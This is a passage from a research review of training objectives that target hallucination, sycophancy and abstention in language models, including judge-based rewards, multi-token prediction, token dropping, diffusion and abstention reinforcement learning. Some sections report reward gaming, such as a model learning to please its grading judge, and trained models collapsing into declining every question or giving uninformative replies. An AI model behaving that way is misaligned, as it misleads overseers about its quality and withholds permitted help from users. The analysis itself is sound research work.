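Going from 8 attempts to 16 more than quadrupled the number of comparisons and raised factuality by 0.7 points. The shortcut lowered factuality by only 1.2 points, but it lowered the quality win rate by almost 19 points. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with a fine-tuned judge of 8 billion parameters also lowered the win rate in the quality experiments, from 84.3% to 72.1%.

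Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token prediction, but they don't say how much slower overall. They argue that computing power will keep growing after developers run out of good new text, so methods that extract more from each document will eventually work better. They may be right, but a developer with the same computing budget could have trained the baseline on far more text or used a larger model.

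### Can the judge be trusted?

GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards in the factuality run and then graded most of the factuality tests, so the trained model may have learned to write what this judge accepts. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions are scored without a judge, and there the gains over ordinary training were 6.2 and 7.0 points. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but the much larger gains on web text and summaries are less certain. This concern applies less to the safety result, because a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B supplied the safety rewards and GPT-OSS-120B only graded the outputs.

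The judge also makes mistakes. Given 200 human-written suffixes and no reference, it labelled 21% definite hallucinations, while GPT-4o labelled 2% under the same instructions. Giving the judge a reference helped. When the two models judged machine-written continuations against the original suffix, they agreed 73% of the time on average, ranging from 57% to 95% depending on the wording of the instructions.

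One result casts doubt on the factuality average. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger base model, scored 26.3, below the 42.3 of the original 1.4-billion-parameter model. Yet it answered 66.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 26.4% for the smaller model, and did better on TruthfulQA and the biographies. Its average was low because it won only 8% to 15% of the HaluEval comparisons. The larger model is unlikely to know less, so HaluEval as used here probably measures something other than knowledge, perhaps how neatly a base model ends its answer.

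Another objection is that developers also trained the judge by next-token prediction. If that objective produces over-compliance, as Gao and colleagues argue, the judge could pass the fault on. This matters little for missing facts, such as a stranger's birthday, because the original suffix gives the judge the answer. But an ordinary document doesn't show whether a speaker should have given way, so the judge's own tendencies would matter there.

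Tan and colleagues found and corrected one bias in their judge models. Untrained judges tended to choose continuations that seemed complete over those that fitted the context, and Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance at telling original suffixes from deliberately spoiled ones. After training on examples with known answers, it scored above 90% on validation data. A developer could presumably correct a bias toward sycophancy the same way, given enough examples of justified and unjustified agreement.

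### Safety and factuality improve separately

Tan and colleagues also tested each trained model on the goals it was not trained for. SlimPajama is a filtered web corpus. The researchers selected the RedPajama text for unsafe content from a less filtered corpus.

| Training | Text | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary | SlimPajama | 44.0 | 76.9 |
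| Quality reward | SlimPajama | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Quality and factuality rewards | SlimPajama | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary | RedPajama | 40.8 | 75.5 |
| Quality and safety rewards | RedPajama | 38.0 | 91.1 |

The safety-trained model scored 2.8 points lower on factuality than the matched baseline. Factuality training raised safety by about 8 points, but so did training for quality alone, and the factuality reward itself added only 0.2 points. Tan and colleagues' summary, that neither kind of training optimises for the other, simplifies this effect of factuality training on safety.

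This result counts against the idea that a single disposition to comply produces both unsafe text and invented facts, because a reward that weakened such a disposition for one purpose should have helped with the other. It therefore also counts against expecting one set of neurons to control every form of over-compliance. The evidence isn't decisive, since the model could have learned to avoid insults without any change in a deeper tendency. The tests also measured toxic continuations and factual errors, neither of which has to involve pleasing anyone, and each row of the table appears to come from a single training run.

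A developer can't reward one kind of good behaviour and count on the others to follow. Tan and colleagues suggest adding the rewards together or writing a single judge prompt that covers everything. To reduce over-compliance, a developer would need separate instructions for false premises, misleading passages and mistaken objections, and would have to remove the assumption that the prefix is true from the factuality instructions.

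### A model that judges its own text

In later work, Tan and colleagues also trained the model to judge its own continuations. After each one, the model writes a short assessment and a verdict of safe or unsafe. The training loss is the DPO loss on the continuations plus an ordinary log loss on these assessments, with the judge's written reasoning as the target.

The first versions labeled almost everything safe, and flagged fewer than 10% of examples on a balanced test. This happened because, as the model's text improved, most of the verdicts it was trained to imitate were "safe". Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe continuations fixed this and brought verdict accuracy to about 86%.

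The safety average rose to 94.6, and to 98.2 when the model wrote eight continuations and software kept the one the model rated safest. On XSTest's harmful requests, this selection made 88.5% of the final responses safe. Without it, 65.2% of responses were safe, compared with 60.9% for a similar model without self-judgement. Most of the benefit on these requests therefore comes from discarding bad responses, which requires the model to write eight responses and 64 assessments for every request.

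### Rewards for better prediction

Other researchers have brought reinforcement learning into pre-training to improve reasoning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in writing before it predicted the next token. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the document and 0 otherwise. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on competition mathematics. The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted them directly. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. For each predicted token, the model made eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens, so learning from one token could require writing about 65,000.

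This reward could make the model guess more often. A wrong token and a refusal to guess both score zero, so in the birthday example the model does best by always naming a date. The Astral Codex Ten account of why models guess fits this objective well, though it doesn't fit log loss. Dong and colleagues did not test for factual errors.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that stays closer to log loss. The model writes a thought $c$ before the next token, and the reward is

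$$r(c) = \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar q(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar q$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4 earns ln 4, or 1.39. In the birthday example, a thought that led the model to put 99% on one arbitrary date would earn 5.90 − 10.47, or −4.57, on average. The reward thus discourages baseless confidence but, like log loss, doesn't encourage abstention.

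Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured the computation their method required more carefully than the other teams. Training on 170 million tokens with their method took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion, or about 35 times as much per token. With computation matched, their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 38.0% for the ordinary one. In another experiment, post-training reduced a 12-billion-parameter model's lead over its baseline from 18.5 points to 2.8.

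Tan and colleagues combined reasoning with a judge during mid-training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote thoughts before continuing a document, and the judge rewarded it when the continuation was close enough to the original. After the same post-training, this model averaged 37.9% on five reasoning tests, compared with 16.5% for a model mid-trained on ordinary text. Because this judge again rewards agreement with the document, it wouldn't teach a model to depart from a document that is wrong.

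*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects to using a single fixed continuation as the standard and instead rewards success on tasks with checkable answers. This avoids treating only one wording as correct, but few situations in which assistants over-comply have an answer that software can check.

Imitation and reward-based training also partly overlap. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as another case of the likelihood training used in the other stages, and reward-filtered training is a simple example. A developer who changes the objective in this way must still decide what the judge should prefer, including when a model should disagree with the text it is given.

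## Objectives changed for speed or fluency

Most objectives meant to make models more honest or safer remain untested above a few billion parameters. Developers have changed the pre-training objective at much larger scale for other reasons, mainly to make models write faster and solve more programming problems. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, learned to predict two tokens at each position instead of one, through a second term added to the ordinary next-token loss. In trials of this method, smaller models lost little knowledge or fluency. Objectives that discard part of the ordinary loss, or abandon left-to-right prediction, have been tested in matched comparisons only up to about 7 billion parameters. Hardly any of this work measured hallucination, sycophancy or abstention, so it provides evidence about capability loss rather than over-compliance.

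### Predicting several tokens at once

A language model normally ends in one output head, the part that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, put several heads on top of a shared network. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the first head predicts "Sweden", and the second predicts the token after that without seeing "Sweden". With $n$ heads the loss is

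$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i(x_{t+i-1} \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $q_i$ is the prediction of head $i$. With one head this is the ordinary log loss. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that next-token training latches on to local patterns and neglects the harder choices that shape the rest of a text.

They trained models of six sizes on code. To keep the number of parameters equal, they removed one layer from the shared network for each head they added. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that the models solved on the first attempt in two standard tests.

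| Parameters | MBPP, one token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, one token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3B | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3B | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7B | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The new loss hurt the two smallest models and helped the largest. Researchers who stopped at 600 million parameters would have rejected it, which is a reason not to dismiss an honesty objective just because it fails in a very small model.

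Results on ordinary text were weaker. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens, predicting two tokens left the average benchmark score unchanged and predicting four lowered it slightly. That average included closed-book questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Summarization scores rose by about half a ROUGE-L point, but the gain shrank to 0.3 points after 500 billion tokens. On school mathematics, the two-token model was ahead of the ordinary one after 200 billion tokens and behind it after 500 billion.

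The timing of the change also mattered. When Gloeckle and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on code with the four-token loss, the model did not do significantly better than with the ordinary loss. They suspect that the new loss disrupts an already trained model too abruptly. The honesty objectives that researchers tried on already trained models may have had the same problem.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

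The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a modified design in which an extra module receives the true next token and predicts the one after it. DeepSeek multiplied the loss for this extra prediction by 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and by 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion, so ordinary next-token prediction always had the larger weight.

DeepSeek tested the change on two smaller models, with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters, and compared each with a baseline trained on the same data. Each cell lists the score without the extra module, then with it.

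| Test | 15.7B | 228.7B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 56.9 → 57.7 | 67.0 → 67.3 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 22.7 → 22.3 | 27.2 → 28.5 |
| MMLU | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |

Recall and the models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. The largest gains were in code and mathematics. The recall tests count correct answers, so they don't distinguish invented answers from refusals to answer. DeepSeek's comparison did not measure hallucination, sycophancy or abstention.

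DeepSeek's comparison also left out the training time added by the extra module, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, measured the overhead on a 1.2-billion-parameter model with three extra heads. Each training token took 26% more computation, and training ran 21% slower. DeepSeek added only one module, so its overhead was probably smaller.

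Developers recover some of this when people use the model. The extra module drafts a token ahead, and the main model checks the draft while producing its own next token. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the main model accepts 80–90% of these drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

That saving helps explain why the method spread. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that adopted DeepSeek's design, and Teoh adds DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Smaller developers have had less reason to adopt it. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on an open Korean model, compared next-token and multi-token prediction in a small model trained on 60 billion tokens. Next-token prediction did better overall, and the team kept it.

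In Teoh's own experiments, the extra heads slightly reduced fluency. Trained on the same 31.5 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.89 with the extra heads and 10.57 without them. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.8% for both, although the model with the extra heads used more computation.

Teoh attributes the loss of fluency to noise in the extra heads' training signal. Part of each head's signal pulls its predictions towards the probabilities the model will give after seeing the intervening tokens. The rest depends on which token happened to appear in the document, and this noisier part made up about 80% of the signal reaching the shared network. Removing this part from the signal to the shared network lowered perplexity to 10.74 and raised accuracy to 57.3%, with almost no added overhead.

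These changes don't remove the incentive to guess, because the main head still learns from log loss. In Teoh's version, the extra heads learn to match the main head's predictions, including its guesses. Teoh tested perplexity, speed, benchmarks, code and mathematics, but not factual errors or any form of over-compliance.

### What to do with a surprising token

Other methods exclude some of the text from the loss by setting its weight $m_t$ to zero. They treat high loss differently, because a surprising token may be a mistake in the corpus or a fact the model has not yet learned.

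Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, treat high loss as a sign of bad data. They trained small networks to write headlines for news articles. In a sample of 300 human-written headlines, 35% contained facts missing from the text the network was given, such as the day of an announcement. These headlines had an average total loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Their method, loss truncation, trains normally at first, then excludes the examples with the highest loss.

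*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) selects training tokens by comparing the losses of two models. Lin and colleagues first train a reference model on carefully chosen text. For each token, they subtract the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training, and they train only on the 60–70% of tokens where the difference is largest. This tends to exclude tokens on which both models have a high loss, which are probably unpredictable.

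Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, do roughly the reverse of loss truncation. They fine-tune the model only on the quarter of tokens with the highest loss, reasoning that high loss tends to accompany gaps in the model's knowledge.

Suppose a true birthday appears only once in the corpus. The model gives the right date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.90, and the other words in the sentence have a total loss of 20.5. In the table, loss truncation is assumed to drop any sentence with a total loss above 25.

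| Method | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 5.90 for the date | The model trains on the date |
| Loss truncation | 20.5 + 5.90 = 26.4 for the sentence | The whole sentence drops out |
| Rho-1, reference model doesn't know the date | 5.90 − 5.90 = 0 | The date probably drops out |
| Rho-1, reference model gives it 90% | 5.90 − 0.11 = 5.79 | The model trains on the date |
| Highest-loss quarter | 5.90 for the date | The model almost certainly trains on the date |

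Neither loss truncation nor the highest-loss method can distinguish a rare fact from a misprint with the same loss. Rho-1 can, but only if its reference model has already learned the fact. It is therefore better suited to focusing training on a chosen subject than to teaching a model rare facts.

Dropping a whole sentence should also affect guessing differently from dropping a single token. Dropping the sentence gives the model less practice at starting sentences that need a date. If only the date is dropped, the model still learns to write "was born on" and then has to continue with something. Masking facts caused a similar problem in Zhao and colleagues' lookup models, which kept writing biographies, mostly unsupported, when the database was off.

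### Accuracy and fluency after dropping text

Of these three methods, only loss truncation has a direct test of factual accuracy. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Headlines from the truncated model scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary model using its best generation method and 3.63 for human-written headlines. But Kang and Hashimoto also filtered the truncated model's output, by generating many headlines and choosing from the tenth with the highest probability under the model. They did not report factual accuracy for truncation alone, or for the ordinary model with the same filter, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the new loss.

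They did test truncation alone. It raised the quality score, which is based on human ratings, from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered the diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding the filter raised quality to 0.92 but cut diversity to 0.12, so most of the loss of diversity came from the filter.

The method also discarded a lot of sound text. Kang and Hashimoto set the fraction to drop at 60%, although only about 35% of headlines contained new facts. The method must therefore have dropped at least a quarter of all headlines even though the article supported them. A headline-writing model can tolerate this loss because the facts it needs are in the article. In pre-training, the same rule would remove many of the rare facts that a model has no other chance to learn.

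Rho-1 reports results only on capability. Lin and colleagues used selection to continue training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. The model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% with ordinary training. On 80 billion tokens of general text, selection raised the small model's average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

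Much of the mathematical gain seems to come from the reference model, which was trained on half a billion tokens of selected mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. The baseline was not trained on that material. On six of the tests, the gain was 22.6 points with this reference model, but only 3.3 points when Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead.

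Selecting tokens saves less computation than it appears to. Lin and colleagues count only the selected tokens as training tokens, but the model still has to process the whole text, and the reference model has to score it. Liu, Benjamin and Zador acknowledge that, for the same reason, selecting tokens saves very little in large models.

In the researchers' own experiments, training on the highest-loss tokens improved answers to requests like those in the training data but worsened performance on other tasks. To fix this, they trained the model to match an ordinarily fine-tuned copy of itself on the remaining tokens. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the tests covered general requests, instruction following and mathematics. The paper mentions hallucination as a motive but does not measure it. Neither this study nor Rho-1 tested sycophancy or abstention.

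### Filling in masked text

Text diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. In the most common kind, training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at once, which can make it much faster than a model that writes one token at a time.

The penalty on each hidden token is still log loss, and Kalai and colleagues' bound applies whatever the order of prediction.

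Diffusion models need much more training computation than next-token models, but the measured gap is shrinking. The usual estimate, from Nie and colleagues (2025), is that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They got 17.8 times with the older scoring method, and 12.8 times when they scored the same models in the order the models actually fill in the blanks.

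Better designs narrowed the gap further. Many recent diffusion models split the text into blocks, write them from left to right, and fill in blanks only within each block. With blocks of 32 tokens and separate networks for reading and writing, the multiple was 7.8, and with blocks of four it was 3.0. A block of one token would amount to next-token prediction, so part of the reduction comes from moving back towards the standard objective.

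Models that predicted text better generally had higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks, so the disadvantage appears in capability as well as in the loss. The ranking can change when training text is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which diffusion models overtook next-token models after many passes over the same data.

Diffusion may also produce more varied text. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a next-token model and a diffusion model on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The next-token model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. The diffusion model made occasional grammatical mistakes. The comparison is weak evidence about large models because the training set was so small and the next-token model had begun to overfit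 before training ended.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vicentino measured hallucination, sycophancy or abstention. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) examines hallucination. It notes that open diffusion models had caught up with next-token models on general benchmarks before anyone systematically compared how the two hallucinate. It also describes kinds of error distinctive to diffusion, so changing the order of prediction evidently does not remove hallucination.

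### Supplement or replacement

Next-token prediction is still the dominant pre-training objective, according to *NITP* (2026). Its proposed method keeps the next-token loss and adds a second loss for predicting a numerical representation of the next token's meaning. Diffusion models replace the objective, and one, LLaDA 2.0, has reached 100 billion parameters. But the matched models in Wang and colleagues' study had at most 2.1 billion, not counting vocabulary embeddings.

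Evidence from models with hundreds of billions of parameters indicates that developers can supplement next-token loss with modest drawbacks, but it does not show what they would lose by weakening that loss. Multi-token prediction keeps the next-token target and adds further targets from the same document, whereas IDK-tuning shifts part of the target probability away from the correct token. Vempala's caution about rewarding "I don't know" during pre-training therefore remains untested in large models.

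## Training models to abstain after pre-training

A developer who shares Vempala's caution can keep next-token prediction and teach the model to abstain after pre-training. A change to pre-training is worth making only if it works better than this. In one of the best results, reinforcement learning cut an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on PopQA from 71 to 27 per 100 questions and barely affected its other skills. But similar training has also produced models that decline every question or none, and a separate filter that hides doubtful answers often works about as well. Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual errors.

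### A scoring rule for abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't fully remove the errors left by pre-training because developers tune their models to benchmarks that reward guessing by scoring a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

In 2025 they proposed that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and an error $-t/(1-t)$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

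$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 on average by answering, one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6, and a guess at the unknown birthday loses 2.99. Because the rule scores complete answers, it also avoids a weakness of IDK-tuning, which penalises a model for being unsure between two good wordings.

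Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved the score at every threshold they tried.

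The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too rarely. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the rule is evidently not enough if it misjudges how likely it is to be right.

### Rewarding responses without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging training result. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, with Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. For each response, software finds relevant passages from the web, and a larger model checks the whole response against them. The reward is 0 if the checker finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a right answer.

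On its own, this reward amounts to setting $t$ to 1, so the safest policy would be never to answer. The objective therefore needs a second term that penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses.

With a suitable penalty, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms; the published rates imply a drop from about 20 right answers per 100 questions to 18. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

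The abstentions did not come from lost knowledge. When the instructions required an answer, the model's accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. In the biographies it wrote, correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect ones fell from about 21 to 5. Its average score over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following rose from 61.6 to 62.2. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, so the procedure ruled out a large loss on them.

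IDK-tuning removed about 91% of Mistral-7B's errors on PopQA, compared with 62% here, but the model also lost 42% of its right answers, compared with 12% here. The two experiments used different models and question formats, and the IDK-tuned model attempted far fewer questions, so the figures don't show which method is better. They do suggest that changing pre-training has no obvious advantage in preserving right answers.

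### Collapse into silence or guessing

Other attempts have been less stable. TruthRL (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this reward on Llama-3.1-8B with several batch sizes (the amount of data used for each update). With the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. It then stopped learning, because the training method relies on differences between responses to the same question, and the responses were all the same.

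The table shows their main results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. The first three columns of figures are from Natural Questions, and the last shows correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt allowing abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
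| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 53.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 62.5 |

TruthRL's reward also made the model abstain on 28.1% of the reasoning tasks, although the training questions were purely factual. KARL avoids most of this loss by adjusting the reward to whether the model seems able to answer the question. Abstaining earns the full reward if none of the model's sampled responses to a question is right, and is penalized as much as an error otherwise. Training begins with a mixture of this reward and simple right-or-wrong scoring, which builds up accuracy first. The mixture matters because a model that began with right-or-wrong scoring alone stopped abstaining and never learned to do so again.

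Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model gets half the training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.6 on the easy questions and −2.2 on the hard ones, or −0.8 overall. The model should learn to tell the two kinds apart, but it can improve its score faster by becoming less willing to answer any question.

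If the model answers with probability $a$, the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model both affect its tendency to answer in proportion to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Both effects are therefore weak once the model rarely answers, and little remains to make it answer more often again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.8 towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

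Che and colleagues confirmed this on 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs, although the model still got 94–97% right when forced to answer. The collapse disappeared when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed in a single run, and started answering again only after about 6,000 updates. They chose the mixture of questions to meet their conditions for collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how often collapse would happen in practice.

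GRPO, a common training method, can also cancel the confidence threshold for answering. It subtracts the average reward in a group of responses from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong response gets −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is 1, 3 or 9 points. If the eighth is right, it gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer chose.

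This may help explain why answer rates are so hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention worth −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points, which should set the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions attempted varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, the model attempted more questions when abstaining earned more points, although it should have attempted fewer.

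### Training a stated confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first applied Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and stated a random threshold with each problem. The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty.

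They then made the model answer every problem and state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Software hides the answer if $c$ is below the user's threshold. Averaging a rescaled version of the scoring rule over all thresholds gives the reward

$$R = 2cy - c^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The reward therefore favours both honest confidence and better answers.

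This version did not reduce mathematical accuracy. The model solved 75.5% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 70.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, it solved 39.5%, compared with 36.1%. On BeyondAIME, the model also gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90.2% of the time, compared with 78.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 70.6% for GPT-5.

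Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, but right answers ranked above wrong ones 70.4% of the time, up from 56.1%. Still, at a threshold of 0.5, the system correctly decided whether to show or hide its answer for only 54.0% of questions. Since so few answers were right, it must have shown wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. Wu and colleagues report results only for mathematics and factual questions, so the effect on writing, coding and instruction following is unknown.

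Che and colleagues recommend the same separation, and it prevented the collapse in their experiments. The share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They also show that the reward should give more weight to right answers than to accurate confidence. Wu and colleagues' formula weights them equally, so a model that is never right and reports zero confidence has no incentive to improve.

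### Filters outside the model

Abstention training may be unnecessary if separate software decides which answers to show. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, then fitted a small classifier to their internal activations to make that decision. They compared this approach with three methods that train models to abstain, at the same share of questions attempted. Its average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of the other two. The lead over TruthRL came from one reasoning model, and TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other two models. Developers can also change the classifier's threshold without retraining anything.

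Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used Qwen3-14B to compare reinforcement learning with a filter trained to predict whether an answer was right. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, and none of the variations they tested gave a consistent improvement. Three runs of the filter took 1.9 hours. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the trained filter raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

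The learned filter did not transfer well. On Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on, 43.0% of the answers it showed were wrong, and at the thresholds tested the system would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The automatic grading probably marked some correct answers as wrong, but after a partial human review the score was still slightly below zero.

Trained abstention has similar trouble in unfamiliar settings. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents with each question, tested models fine-tuned to abstain. One 7-billion-parameter model's correct abstention rate rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. The test was somewhat unfair to this model because it was trained to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

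### Acting before or after pre-training

Later training takes much less compute than pre-training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that 100 updates of reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model took about 20 processor-hours, not counting the fine-tuning before it. Pre-training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for a week on 32 processors takes about 5,400 processor-hours. The difference is smaller for continued pre-training, as in IDK-tuning, but a developer who chooses the wrong reward after pre-training can still correct it without changing the base model.

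The main argument for changing pre-training is that instruction tuning leaves the H-Neurons nearly unchanged, at least in some models. But ordinary instruction tuning isn't designed to change them. Without any new pre-training, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward greatly changed how often a model guessed. KARL, designed by several of the *H-Neurons* researchers, also leaves the base model's pre-training unchanged.

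A better argument for early intervention would be that abstention learned late is fragile. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed one Llama 3.1 base model through the stages of post-training. Instruction tuning sharply reduced its abstention on questions lacking necessary information, and later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also made it abstain less. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to new subjects. But these post-training stages could also weaken a tendency to abstain acquired in pre-training. Instead of intervening early, a developer could put abstention training last.

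No study appears to have given the same abstention training to models pre-trained with different losses. In the closest comparison, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues' placeholder models were tuned to abstain, but they differed from their baselines in training text, not in the loss. The missing experiment matters because later training can erase an early advantage, as it nearly did in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' work on reasoning.

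The scoring rule could also cover some other forms of over-compliance. If a user disputes a right answer and $t$ is 0.75, the model earns 1 point for keeping the answer, earns 0 for saying "I don't know", and loses 3 for switching to a wrong answer. When a question contains a false premise, the grader would have to count correcting it as a right answer. Developers would need to add such conversations to the training questions, which in these experiments were mostly ordinary requests for facts or solutions. Harmful requests need a different rule, because this one gives full marks for accurate instructions on making a weapon.
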